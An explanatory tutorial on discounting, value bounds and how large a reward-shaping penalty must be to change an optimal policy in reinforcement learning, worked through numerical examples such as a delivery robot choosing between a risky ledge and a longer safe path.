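# Reward shaping and penalty size in discounted reinforcement learning

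## What are discounting, value and reward shaping?

Reinforcement learning is a class of methods for training a decision-maker, called the agent, by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number called the reward. The designer doesn't tell the agent which action was right, and has to convey the goal through the rewards alone. The agent learns to choose actions that make the sum of its rewards as large as possible.

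Usually the sum is weighted so that a reward counts for less the later it comes. This is called discounting, and Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, call it the most popular criterion in the field. Designers who want to forbid an action usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent takes it. But discounting shrinks penalties as well as rewards, so even a large penalty may have little effect on the agent's choice if it comes much later.

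### A robot with two paths

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones.

For example, a delivery robot might have to bring a parcel to a shelf by one of two paths. The short path runs along an unfenced ledge and takes two steps, and on the second step the robot slips off with probability 0.05. The long path goes through three corridors, takes four steps and is safe. The robot receives a reward of 10 on the step that reaches the shelf and 0 on every other step. A delivery or a fall ends the run.

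| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Short path | Ledge | 0 |
| Ledge | Go on | Shelf (95%) or a fall (5%) | 10 or 0 |
| Start | Long path | First corridor | 0 |
| First corridor | Go on | Second corridor | 0 |
| Second corridor | Go on | Third corridor | 0 |
| Third corridor | Go on | Shelf | 10 |

So far the rewards contain no objection to falling as such. A fall costs the robot its delivery, and that is all.

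A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. Policies can involve chance, but every MDP with finitely many states and actions has at least one best policy that doesn't (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). This robot has only one real choice, at the start, so we need to compare only two policies.

### Return, value and the Bellman equation

The return is the discounted sum of the rewards along one run:

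G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a successful trip along the ledge has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and a fall has a return of 0. The long path gives the reward of 10 two steps later than the ledge does, so its return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29.

The same policy can lead to different returns, so values are defined as averages. The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return from that state under a given policy. The action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the agent first takes action a in state s and follows the policy from then on. At the start, the action value is 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 0 = 8.55 for the short path and 7.29 for the long path.

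An optimal policy has a value at least as high as that of any other policy in every state. Here, the optimal policy sends the robot along the ledge, where it will fall about once in twenty trips. This is the correct solution to the problem as the designer specified it.

With two paths and a handful of steps, one can simply list the possible runs. Larger problems need something better, and nearly all of the theory rests on a recursion, the Bellman equation. For optimal values, which carry a star, it reads

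Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V\*(s′)], where V\*(s) is the largest Q\*(s, a) over the available actions.

Here r(s, a) is the expected reward on the current step, s′ is the next state, and E averages over the possible next states. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state.

We can use it by hand by working backwards from the end. The third corridor is worth 10, because the next step delivers the parcel. The second corridor is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, the first is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, and the long path from the start is worth 0.9 × 8.1 = 7.29, as before. The ledge is worth 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5, so the short path is worth 0.9 × 9.5 = 8.55. The optimal value of the start is the larger of the two path values, V\* = 8.55.

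A computer can do the same without knowing where the end is, using value iteration. It starts with a guess for every state's value, then repeatedly updates all the values at once using the right-hand side of the equation. If the guesses are all zero, the robot's problem takes three rounds. The first finds the correct values of the ledge and the third corridor, the second those of the start and the second corridor, and the third that of the first corridor. Each round carries the effect of a reward or penalty back one more step and multiplies it by γ.

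### Why later rewards count for less

Discounting is partly a mathematical convenience. An agent that receives a reward of 1 per step forever has an infinite total, and policies with infinite totals are hard to compare. With γ below 1, the same rewards add up to a finite 1/(1−γ). This sum limits how far any reward or penalty can move a value. But γ also changes which behaviour is best, so it needs an interpretation, and two are common.

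One reason to discount is impatience. People often prefer a reward now to the same reward later, and money now can earn interest. According to Dewanto and Gallagher, a discount factor of γ corresponds to an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, which is about 11% for γ = 0.9 and about 1% for γ = 0.99. Designers often want an agent to be impatient so that it finishes its task sooner. Murphy shows this with a row of five cells in which entering the last cell earns 1 and reaching either end stops the run. If γ = 0, only the next reward counts, so both directions are worth 0 to an agent in the middle cell. If γ = 1, both are worth 1, since an agent that starts the wrong way can still turn round and reach the last cell. The values help the agent choose a direction only when γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, for example, the direct route is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.729.

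The other interpretation of discounting is that rewards are not discounted, but the process ends with probability 1−γ after each step, for example because someone switches the robot off or the engine fails. The agent collects the reward at step t only if the process has survived t steps, which happens with probability γᵗ. The expected undiscounted total therefore equals the discounted sum. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) calls it a mistake to think of the discounted setting as having an infinite horizon, since it amounts to a process of finite but random length.

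Under this interpretation, the robot's preference for the ledge makes sense. At γ = 0.9, each step carries a 10% risk that the process ends. The long path adds two steps, which the process survives with probability 0.9² = 0.81. The ledge adds a 5% risk of falling, which the robot survives with probability 0.95, so the ledge is safer. At γ = 0.99, the probability of surviving the two extra steps rises to 0.98. The long path is then worth 9.70 and the short one 9.41, so the optimal robot stays off the ledge even without a penalty. The optimal path changes where γ² = 0.95, at a γ of about 0.975.

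Dewanto and Gallagher recount a 1966 result by Smallwood that in any finite MDP, the discount factors from 0 to 1 divide into finitely many intervals, with switching points like this one between them, and some policy is optimal throughout each interval. A policy that stays optimal as γ approaches 1 is called Blackwell optimal, and every finite MDP has one. For the robot, it is the long path. Whether a high γ makes penalties unnecessary depends on how likely the accident is. If the robot slipped only once in 1,000 crossings, the switching point would rise to 0.9995, and at γ = 0.99 the robot would choose the ledge again.

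As Dewanto and Gallagher also point out, the stopping interpretation cannot represent endings that the agent's own behaviour causes, because the chance of stopping, 1−γ, is the same in every state and for every action. The robot's fall is such an ending, so the transition probabilities have to include it.

### The effective horizon

If the process survives to step t with probability γᵗ, its expected length is 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ) steps. This number is the effective horizon, a rough measure of how far ahead rewards still matter. In Murphy's example, each step lasts a tenth of a second, so γ = 0.95 gives a horizon of 20 steps, or two seconds.

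A reward exactly one effective horizon away still keeps more than a third of its weight, so the effective horizon is not a cut-off. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that contain all but a share ε of the total weight, which is log ε / log γ, rounded up. The last column of the table shows this measure with ε set at 1%.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 10 steps away | Weight of a reward 100 steps away | Steps that hold 99% of the weight |
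|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.35 | 0.00003 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 4,603 |

The rows differ more than they appear to. To weigh as much as a penalty of 1 today, a penalty 100 steps ahead must be about 38,000 at γ = 0.9, but only about 1.1 at γ = 0.999.

A sensible γ depends on how long a step lasts. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of an industrial process with hourly decisions and a 70% chance of lasting 20 years. Twenty years is 175,200 hours, and solving γ¹⁷⁵²⁰⁰ = 0.7 gives γ ≈ 0.99999796. The effective horizon is about 490,000 steps, or 56 years. Experiments in reinforcement learning often use much smaller values. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) uses γ = 0.99 in all of its tests with simulated walking and running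 robots, which gives an effective horizon of 100 steps.

### Reward shaping and its two aims

Reward shaping means adding a term F to the original reward r, so the agent learns from r + F. People do this for two quite different reasons.

The first is speed. The delivery robot's reward is zero until the parcel reaches the shelf, so a robot that begins by wandering at random gets no sign of whether it is getting closer. A designer who knows roughly what progress looks like can use F to give the robot a small reward for approaching the shelf. The intended behaviour stays the same, but the agent should find it sooner. The danger is that the agent will pursue the extra reward for its own sake. Murphy gives the example of a football-playing agent with a bonus for making contact with the ball, which might learn to touch it repeatedly and forget about winning. Shaping built from a potential (a number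 for each state) is safe in that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, credit this form of shaping to a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell.

The second aim is to change the behaviour. The designer dislikes what the optimal policy does under r and adds F to make some other policy optimal. Safety penalties have this aim. Thomas and colleagues observe that engineers often know which states they want to rule out, such as a car on the wrong side of the road or a patient whose blood glucose spikes. They attach a penalty to those states that is meant to outweigh anything the agent could gain by entering them.

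A guarantee that F cannot alter the optimal policy therefore makes F safe to use for speeding up learning, but useless for keeping the robot off the ledge.

### How large should a penalty be?

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the designer subtracts a one-off penalty P when the robot falls. On the short path, the robot has a 0.05 probability of falling one step after the choice, so the penalty lowers that path's action value by 0.05 × 0.9 × P = 0.045P. The long path is worth 7.29 whatever the size of P.

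| Penalty for a fall | Value of the short path | Optimal choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.55 | Short |
| 10 | 8.10 | Short |
| 20 | 7.65 | Short |
| 30 | 7.20 | Long |

A penalty of 20 is twice the reward for a delivery, but it does not change what an optimal robot does. It lowers the robot's expected return, but the robot stays on the ledge. Jenner and colleagues note that multiplying all rewards by the same positive constant never changes which policies are optimal, so a penalty is large or small only in comparison with the other rewards.

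A very large penalty can cause problems for an agent that has to estimate values from experience. An agent that already knows the whole MDP and solves it exactly would make the same choice here with a penalty of 30 or 10,000. But for a learning agent, a penalty of 10,000 means that each trip along the ledge returns either 9 or −9,000. The average return over ten trips is 9 if the agent never falls and about −892 if it falls once, and both are far from the true value of −441. If the agent stores its values in a neural network and trains it by reducing squared errors, as the method of Thomas and colleagues does, an occasional target of −9,000 can also keep the network from learning the difference between 7 and 9 that the agent needs to choose well everywhere else. An agent that falls early may stop going near the ledge before it finds out whether there is a careful way across.

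## How far can one reward or penalty move a value?

A penalty for falling off the ledge lowers the value of the short path by its size times its probability times its discount weight. The same calculation works for any penalty the agent can receive only once. Calculating the effect of recurring penalties, or the highest and lowest possible values, also requires the sum of the discount weights.

The weights of the first n steps form a geometric series, S = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γⁿ⁻¹. Subtracting γS from S cancels every term except 1 and γⁿ, so S − γS = 1 − γⁿ and S = (1−γⁿ)/(1−γ). As n grows, γⁿ approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1−γ), which is called the effective horizon.

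### The highest and lowest possible values

If every step pays at least r_min and at most r_max, the worst conceivable run pays r_min on every step and the best pays r_max. Every return G therefore satisfies

r_min/(1−γ) ≤ G ≤ r_max/(1−γ).

A value is an average of returns, so it can't lie outside their range. The limits on returns therefore also hold for V and Q under every policy, including the optimal one. The lower limit is called the value floor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every value lies between 0 and 100.

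For optimal action values, Adamczyk, Tiomkin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Soft Q-Learning by Bounding*, tighten the limits a little by using the actual reward of the first step:

r(s, a) + γ r_min/(1−γ) ≤ Q\*(s, a) ≤ r(s, a) + γ r_max/(1−γ).

In the example, an action that pays 0.3 now is worth between 0.3 and 99.3.

When runs can end, these limits have to count 0 as a possible reward, because every step after the end has a reward of 0. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 on every step but the run ends after three. Its return at γ = 0.99 is 2.97, far below the floor of 100 calculated without the 0. The limits can also be correct but loose. The delivery robot's rewards lie between 0 and 10, which gives a ceiling of 100 at γ = 0.9, but the robot delivers only once per run and none of its values exceeds 10.

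The values of two states can differ by at most (r_max − r_min)/(1−γ), the gap between the lowest and highest possible values. The limit is lower if the agent can travel between the states, as *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves for rewards between 0 and 1. If the agent can get from either state to the other for certain in at most k steps, their optimal values differ by at most (1−γᵏ)/(1−γ). From the worse state, the agent can go to the better one, collect at least 0 on the way and then act optimally. That plan is worth at least γᵏ times the better state's value, so the difference is at most 1−γᵏ times that value, which can't exceed 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, counting only ordinary rewards, being in the wrong state therefore lowers the optimal value by at most 9.6 out of a possible 100 if the agent can get to the right one in ten steps.

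### A single penalty

A one-off penalty P, received k steps from now, lowers the return by γᵏP. Since γᵏ is never more than 1, the return never falls by more than P, however long the run lasts. If the agent receives the penalty only with probability q, the value falls by qγᵏP. The table shows the effect of a penalty of 10 at γ = 0.99.

| Delay (steps) | Fall in value if the penalty is certain | Fall in value if its probability is 5% |
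|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 6.05 | 0.30 |
| 100 | 3.66 | 0.18 |
| 500 | 0.066 | 0.0033 |

For a certain penalty 500 steps away to lower the value by 10, it would have to be about 1,520.

If every step gives a reward of at least r_min, apart from the penalty, a single penalty of size P leaves the value at or above r_min/(1−γ) − P. The value reaches this bound only if the penalty comes immediately and every step gives the minimum reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, a single penalty of 10 lowers the bound from 0 to −10, a small change compared with the value range of 100. An agent that earns 1 on every step makes up for an immediate penalty of 10 within 11 steps. Its value is 90, still well above the 50 of an agent that earns 0.5 per step with no penalty.

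Treating the penalty as an ordinary reward, so that r_min is −10, also gives a valid lower bound of −1,000. But that bound is a hundred times too low if the agent can receive the penalty only once.

The analysis so far compares the same policy with and without the penalty. An agent that can change its policy may avoid the penalty and lose less. Adding the penalty therefore lowers the optimal value by no more than it lowers the value of the originally optimal policy.

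### Repeated penalties

A penalty of P on every step lowers the agent's value by P + γP + γ²P + … = P/(1−γ). For a penalty of 10 at γ = 0.99, the reduction is 1,000.

Many accidents can't recur that quickly. After a fall, for example, someone may have to carry the robot back to the start. If penalties are at least m steps apart, the first has a weight of at most 1, the second at most γᵐ, the third at most γ²ᵐ, and so on. These bounds form a geometric series with ratio γᵐ, so the total discounted penalty can't exceed P/(1−γᵐ).

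| Minimum gap between penalties (steps) | Largest possible fall in value (P = 10, γ = 0.99) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 104.6 |
| 100 | 15.8 |
| 500 | 10.07 |

When accidents are 100 steps apart, an endless series of them lowers the value by at most 5.8 more than a single immediate accident does.

A penalty of size P lowers a policy's value by exactly N × P, where the discounted visit count N is the expected number of penalties, each weighted by γ to the power of its delay. N is at most 1 if the penalty can occur only once, 1/(1−γ) if it can recur on every step, and 1/(1−γᵐ) if penalties must be at least m steps apart.

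A per-step penalty c that continues forever is equivalent to a one-off penalty of c/(1−γ) at the start. At γ = 0.99, losing 0.1 on every step is as bad as losing 10 at once. If the per-step penalty stops after n steps, the equivalent one-off penalty is c(1−γⁿ)/(1−γ), which is 6.34 for a penalty of 0.1 over 100 steps at the same γ. *Analyzing and Bridging the Gap Between Maximizing Total Reward and Discounted Reward* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) uses the conversion in reverse, giving a final state the value C by assigning it a reward of (1−γ)C on every step forever. Comparing penalty sizes across papers requires checking whether each penalty is per-step or one-off. For instance, the penalty that Thomas and colleagues attach to failure states is applied on every step forever.

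### Small changes to every reward

Sometimes the rewards are slightly wrong everywhere, for example because the agent uses a learned model of them. If two reward functions differ by at most ε for every state and action, the values they produce differ by at most ε/(1−γ).

Changing the rewards doesn't change how a fixed policy acts, so the same runs occur with the same probabilities. If each reward changes by at most ε, the return on each run changes by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1−γ). The policy's value is the average return over these runs, so it also changes by at most ε/(1−γ).

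There is also an exact formula, a special case of a lemma in *Robust Policy Optimization with Baseline Guarantees* (2015). If V₁, V₂, r₁ and r₂ list the values and rewards for each state under the policy, then

V₁ − V₂ = (I − γM)⁻¹(r₁ − r₂),

where M is the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state and I is the identity matrix. The inverse equals I + γM + γ²M² + …, a geometric series again. Its entries are discounted visit counts, one for each pair of a starting state and a visited state. The change in value is therefore the change in each state's reward, multiplied by how much the policy visits that state.

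The optimum needs a separate argument, because r₁ and r₂ may have different optimal policies. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, derives the bound from the Bellman equation. Let D be the largest difference between Q₁\* and Q₂\* over all states and actions. If every number in a list changes by at most D, the largest number in the list also changes by at most D. So the value of the best action in any next state differs by at most D between the two problems. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other then gives

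|Q₁\*(s, a) − Q₂\*(s, a)| ≤ ε + γD.

This holds for every state and action, including the pair with the largest difference, so D ≤ ε + γD. Rearranging gives D ≤ ε/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, a reward model that is off by up to 0.05 per step can put values off by up to 5. The error reaches 5 when the model is too high by 0.05 everywhere, but in a task that never ends, that error doesn't change which policy is best. But when two actions are nearly tied, a much smaller change in values can change the optimal policy, which is Xu's main concern.

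This bound is too loose to be very useful for a rare penalty. A penalty of 10 in a single state changes one reward by 10, so ε = 10 and the bound is 1,000. If the agent can enter the state only once, the penalty changes a value by at most 10.

### Normalised values

Some papers, such as Ebtekar and Cohen's *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), multiply every value by (1−γ). The weights on the rewards, (1−γ)γᵗ, then add up to 1, so a normalised value is a weighted average of the rewards and lies between r_min and r_max. Normalising doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes a one-off penalty look much smaller.

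| Quantity | Ordinary values | Normalised values |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible value | r_min/(1−γ) | r_min |
| Highest possible value | r_max/(1−γ) | r_max |
| Fall from one penalty after k steps | γᵏP | (1−γ)γᵏP |
| Largest fall if the penalty can recur on every step | P/(1−γ) | P |
| Largest fall with at least m steps between penalties | P/(1−γᵐ) | (1−γ)P/(1−γᵐ) |
| Lowest possible value with one penalty | r_min/(1−γ) − P | r_min − (1−γ)P |
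| Largest change if each reward changes by at most ε | ε/(1−γ) | ε |

At γ = 0.99, an immediate one-off penalty of 10 lowers a normalised value by only 0.1. If the penalty comes 100 steps later, it lowers the value by 0.037. Ebtekar and Cohen's agent hands control to a trusted mentor when its normalised value is −1 or lower, which at γ = 0.99 corresponds to an ordinary value of −100 or lower. If the agent otherwise expected rewards of 0, a single immediate penalty would have to be at least 100 to trigger the handover.

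### Why learned estimates can leave the limits

True values always obey these limits, but a learning agent has only estimates. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent takes an action a in state s, observes the reward r and the next state s′, and computes a target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. It then moves its estimate Q(s, a) part of the way towards the target. Using an estimate in the target is called bootstrapping.

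A penalty affects the estimates of earlier states through bootstrapping. Suppose an agent always passes through states A, B and C in that order, and leaving C gives a reward of −10 and ends the run. All other rewards are 0, γ is 0.99, the estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate halfway to its target.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| After run 1 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| After run 2 | 0 | −2.48 | −7.5 |
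| After run 3 | −1.23 | −4.95 | −8.75 |
| After run 4 | −3.06 | −6.81 | −9.38 |
| True value | −9.80 | −9.90 | −10 |

The penalty takes three runs to reach A, and after the fourth, the estimate for A is still less than a third of the true value. A penalty spreads back only through states where the best action still leads to it. If B also had a safe exit worth 0, the maximum in the target would come from that exit, and the estimate for A would stay at 0.

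If an agent keeps a separate estimate for each state and action in a table, and every estimate starts at or above the value floor, none can fall below it. Each target is at least r_min + γ r_min/(1−γ) = r_min/(1−γ), which is the floor, so moving an estimate part of the way towards its target keeps it at or above the floor. The same argument works for the ceiling.

A neural network doesn't store a separate estimate for each state. When the agent adjusts the network's weights to correct one state's estimate, other estimates change too, possibly including the one in the target. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt et al., 2018) illustrates the danger with a 1997 example by Tsitsiklis and Van Roy. A single weight w determines the estimates for two states, w for the first and 2w for the second. All rewards are 0, so both true values are 0. Suppose the agent updates only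 the first state, which leads to the second. At γ = 0.99 the target is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w, so if w is positive, the update increases w, which increases the next target. If each update moves the estimate a tenth of the distance to the target, w grows from 1 to about 107 in 50 updates. If w starts at −1, it falls to about −107, and the agent predicts large negative returns even though there are no penalties.

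This kind of runaway growth usually requires a combination known as the deadly triad: shared weights, bootstrapping, and off-policy learning, in which updates don't sample states in the same proportions as the policy visits them. Murphy attributes the problem to bootstrapping methods, which typically don't minimise a fixed objective, so the network's updates also move the target it is trained towards. On-policy learning is safer but can also diverge, according to *Learning to Play* (2026).

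To see how often this happens in practice, van Hasselt and colleagues trained agents on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so every true value had to lie between −100 and 100. With plain Q-learning, estimates left that range in 61% of runs. They often passed a million but typically came back below 100, and they did not grow without bound in any run. Estimates left the range much less often when the agent computed its targets from a separate copy of the network that it updated only occasionally. Estimates from larger networks left the range more often than those from small ones, although the researchers had expected larger networks to behave more like tables.

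Errors also tend to be upward, because the maximum in the target tends to select overestimates, as *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Reinforcement Learning with Off-Policy Critics* (2019) explains. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently 1 too high or 1 too low with equal probability. The larger estimate is 1 in three cases out of four and −1 in the other, so it averages 0.5. A single overestimated action can hide a penalty by making a dangerous state look acceptable.

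### Clipping estimates to the limits

An agent can clip its estimates, replacing any that fall outside the limits with the nearest limit. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017), which trained robot arms to push, slide and pick up objects, clipped its targets to the possible range of −1/(1−γ) to 0, which was −50 to 0 at its γ of 0.98.

If the limits are correct, clipping never makes an estimate worse. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026) proves that clipping two numbers to the same interval never moves them further apart. The true value is already inside the interval, so clipping leaves it unchanged and can't move the estimate further from it. Adamczyk and colleagues use a similar argument to show that the estimates still converge to the true optimal values, because a full round of Bellman updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ and clipping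 adds no error. The proof doesn't extend to neural networks, where correcting the estimate in one state can make the estimate in another worse.

Clipping helps more when the limits are tighter. Suppose a true value is −9.8 and the estimate is −400. If the agent can receive the penalty of 10 only once and other rewards are at least 0, the floor is −10, and clipping reduces the error from 390.2 to 0.2. With a looser floor of −1,000, which allows for a penalty on every step, clipping leaves the estimate at −400. Neither floor corrects an estimate of −3, which is wrong but above both floors.

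Adamczyk and colleagues obtain tighter limits from the current estimates. Let Δ(s, a) be the target for an action, averaged over the possible next states, minus the current estimate. The estimates are then the exact optimal values of the same problem with rewards r − Δ instead of r. By the bound on reward changes, they are within max|Δ|/(1−γ) of the true values, and the limits tighten as the estimates improve. In small random mazes, agents that knew the maze's rewards and transition probabilities learned faster with these limits at every learning rate tested. Fixed limits based on r_min and r_max helped less. The gains were less clear with neural networks.

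Often the designer doesn't know the smallest and largest rewards. In *Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization*, Kubo, Parmas and Ishii (2025) estimate them using the 1st and 99th percentiles of rewards from simulated runs, because a few outliers would make the limits too wide to be useful. They clip the value estimates that go into the targets but not the ones used to train the policy, because a clipped estimate doesn't respond to small changes and so gives the policy no gradient.

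Percentile limits are risky when the outliers are penalties. Suppose ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the agent receives a penalty of 1,000 on one step in a thousand. The 1st percentile is then about 0, and so is the estimated floor. Kubo and colleagues' method sums the next five rewards without clipping them, so a penalty in those steps would still count. But if a penalty further ahead made the remaining value negative, clipping would raise that value to about 0 and remove most of the penalty's effect. *B3C* (2025) avoids this problem by clipping only from above, at the highest return in its training data, to keep overestimates from spreading. This cap can be too low, since a policy better than any in the data may have a higher value. A designer who knows the size P of a one-off penalty can set the floor by hand at r_min/(1−γ) − P.

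## When does a penalty change which policy is best?

A penalty can greatly reduce a policy's value without making any other policy better than it. The delivery robot's best policy is to stay on the ledge when the penalty for a fall is 20 and to take the long path when it is 30, so the best policy changes at some penalty in between. In a finite problem, we can calculate that penalty with a little algebra because each policy's value decreases linearly as the penalty grows.

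### Each policy is a straight line

Take a fixed policy with value V before any penalty and discounted visit count N. A penalty of size P lowers its value to

V − P·N.

Neither V nor N depends on P, because a penalty doesn't change how a fixed policy acts. Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, rely on the same fact when they write a policy's value as a sum of rewards times discounted visit frequencies. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, use the form V − P·N for failure states and call N the discounted risk.

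Plotted against P, a policy is a straight line that starts at height V and falls by N for each unit of penalty. A policy that never triggers the penalty is a flat line. The optimal value at a given P is the height of the highest line there:

V\*(P) = the largest V − P·N over all policies.

For every P, at least one of the finitely many deterministic policies is optimal, so the graph of V\*(P) is the upper edge of finitely many lines. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) describes the same shape for any problem that combines several rewards in a weighted sum. With a penalty, the sum has two terms, the ordinary reward with weight 1 and the penalised event with weight −P.

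The upper edge never rises as P grows, because no line does. It is also convex, so it never gets steeper, and each extra unit of penalty lowers the optimal value by no more than the previous unit did. To prove convexity, take two penalties and the penalty halfway between them. Each line's height at the halfway point is the average of its heights at the two ends, and neither of those can exceed the optimal value at that end. The optimal value at the halfway point is therefore at most the average of the optimal values at the two ends. The same argument works for any other point between them, with a weighted average.

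The best policy can change only where two lines cross. Setting V_A − P·N_A equal to V_B − P·N_B gives

P = (V_B − V_A)/(N_B − N_A).

If B is the higher-reward but riskier policy, the numerator is the value the agent gives up by switching to A, and the denominator is the discounted number of penalised events it avoids. For the delivery robot, these are 8.55 − 7.29 = 1.26 and 0.045, so the optimal path changes at P = 28. If two policies have the same N, their lines are parallel and no penalty changes their order.

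### A short path, a detour and a compromise

Suppose an agent receives 10 for reaching a goal. The short path gets there on the 5th step but crosses a hazard on the 2nd, where the agent pays P and carries on. The detour avoids the hazard and gets there on the 12th step. The first step has weight 1, so the goal has weight γ⁴ on the short path and γ¹¹ on the detour, and the penalty has weight γ. At γ = 0.95, the short path has V = 8.15 and N = 0.95, while the detour has V = 5.69 and N = 0. The best path switches at

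P = (8.15 − 5.69)/0.95 = 2.59.

If the hazard strikes only one time in ten, N falls to 0.095 and the penalty has to be ten times as large, at 25.9. At γ = 0.99, the detour's seven extra steps reduce the agent's return much less, and a penalty of 0.66 is enough when the hazard is certain.

Adding a third path can change these points. Suppose a middle path reaches the goal on its 7th step, and the hazard occurs on its 2nd step with probability 0.3. At γ = 0.95, this path has V = 7.35 and N = 0.285.

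| Penalty | Short path | Middle path | Detour | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.15 | 7.35 | 5.69 | Short |
| 1 | 7.20 | 7.07 | 5.69 | Short |
| 2 | 6.25 | 6.78 | 5.69 | Middle |
| 5 | 3.40 | 5.93 | 5.69 | Middle |
| 6 | 2.45 | 5.64 | 5.69 | Detour |
| 100 | −86.85 | −21.15 | 5.69 | Detour |

The best path now changes at penalties of 1.19 and 5.83. The lines of the short path and the detour still cross at 2.59, but the middle path is worth more there, at 6.61, so that crossing no longer changes which path is best. A designer who overlooked the middle path and set the penalty at 3 would get an agent that still has a 30% chance of hitting the hazard.

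Some compromises are never optimal. If the middle path took ten steps and the hazard struck half the time, its line would lie below the upper edge at every P. Park and colleagues give a simpler example with one state and two kinds of reward. One action gives 3 of the first kind, another gives 3 of the second, and a third, the compromise, gives 1 of each. For any weights on the two kinds that sum to 1, the better of the first two actions has a weighted reward of at least 1.5 per step, while the compromise has only 1.

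### What a larger penalty can do

With all three paths available, a penalty below 1.19 lowers the agent's value but doesn't change its behaviour. Increasing the penalty beyond 5.83 doesn't change the behaviour either. Massiani and colleagues prove that if there is a limit on how long an agent can delay an inevitable failure, some finite penalty keeps every optimal policy out of the failure states it can avoid, and so does any larger penalty. A designer needs to know the competing policies' values and visit counts to calculate the last switching point, here 5.83, exactly. A designer who knows only the range of the rewards has to choose a penalty large enough for the worst task with rewards in that range.

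Between the switching points, raising P can never increase the optimal policy's discounted visit count. Suppose policy A is optimal at penalty P₁ and policy B at a larger penalty P₂. Then

V_A − P₁N_A ≥ V_B − P₁N_B and V_B − P₂N_B ≥ V_A − P₂N_A.

Adding the two inequalities cancels the V terms and leaves (P₂ − P₁)(N_A − N_B) ≥ 0, so N_B can't exceed N_A.

But N is a discounted count, so a larger penalty can increase the undiscounted number of accidents. Suppose γ is 0.95, one policy has a 5% chance of failing at once and is safe afterwards, and another is certain to fail after 100 steps. Their discounted visit counts are 0.05 and 0.95¹⁰⁰ = 0.006. If the first policy earns 1 more in ordinary rewards, the optimal policy changes at P = 1/(0.05 − 0.006), or about 22.7. Above that penalty, the optimal agent fails in every run instead of one run in twenty. At γ = 0.99, the certain failure has a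 visit count of 0.37, so a penalty of any size favours the first policy, which is safer.

### At the switching point

Where two lines cross on the upper edge, both policies are optimal, and so is any random mixture of them. Massiani and colleagues give an example with γ = 0.1, in which an agent can either stay safe for a reward of 0 or take a reward of 1 and fail one step later. The two choices have equal value at P = 10. An optimal agent always fails if the penalty is smaller than that and never fails if it is larger. At P = 10, every failure probability from 0 to 1 has the same value, so a designer who wants to tolerate a limited risk can't set the limit through the penalty alone.

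Two actions may also be tied for best before the designer adds any penalty. Xu proves that an arbitrarily small change to the rewards can then make either one the only best action. In Xu's language model examples, a small penalty for verbosity can be enough to shift a model to shorter answers when several answers earn nearly the same reward.

Xu shows that with entropy regularisation, a bonus for choosing at random, the policy changes continuously with the rewards instead of jumping, though the agent then makes some suboptimal choices. When only the short path and the detour are available, with γ = 0.95 and a bonus weight of 0.1, the agent takes the short path 69% of the time at P = 2.5 and 25% of the time at P = 2.7. Without the bonus, the figures are 100% and 0%.

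### The action gap

The action gap in a state is the difference in value between the best action and the second best (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2015, *Increasing the Action Gap*). A penalty can't change the best action in a state if the expected discounted penalty from that state, under the current optimal policy, is smaller than the gap. The best action loses at most that much value, since the agent can always keep to the old policy, and a penalty can't raise the value of any other action.

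With two paths and γ = 0.95, the gap at the start is 2.46 and the discounted penalty is 0.95P, so the switching point is again 2.59. The test is exact here because the detour never incurs the penalty. If both paths crossed the hazard on their second step, the discounted penalty would still exceed the gap for P above 2.59, but the agent would take the short path at any penalty because both returns would fall by the same amount.

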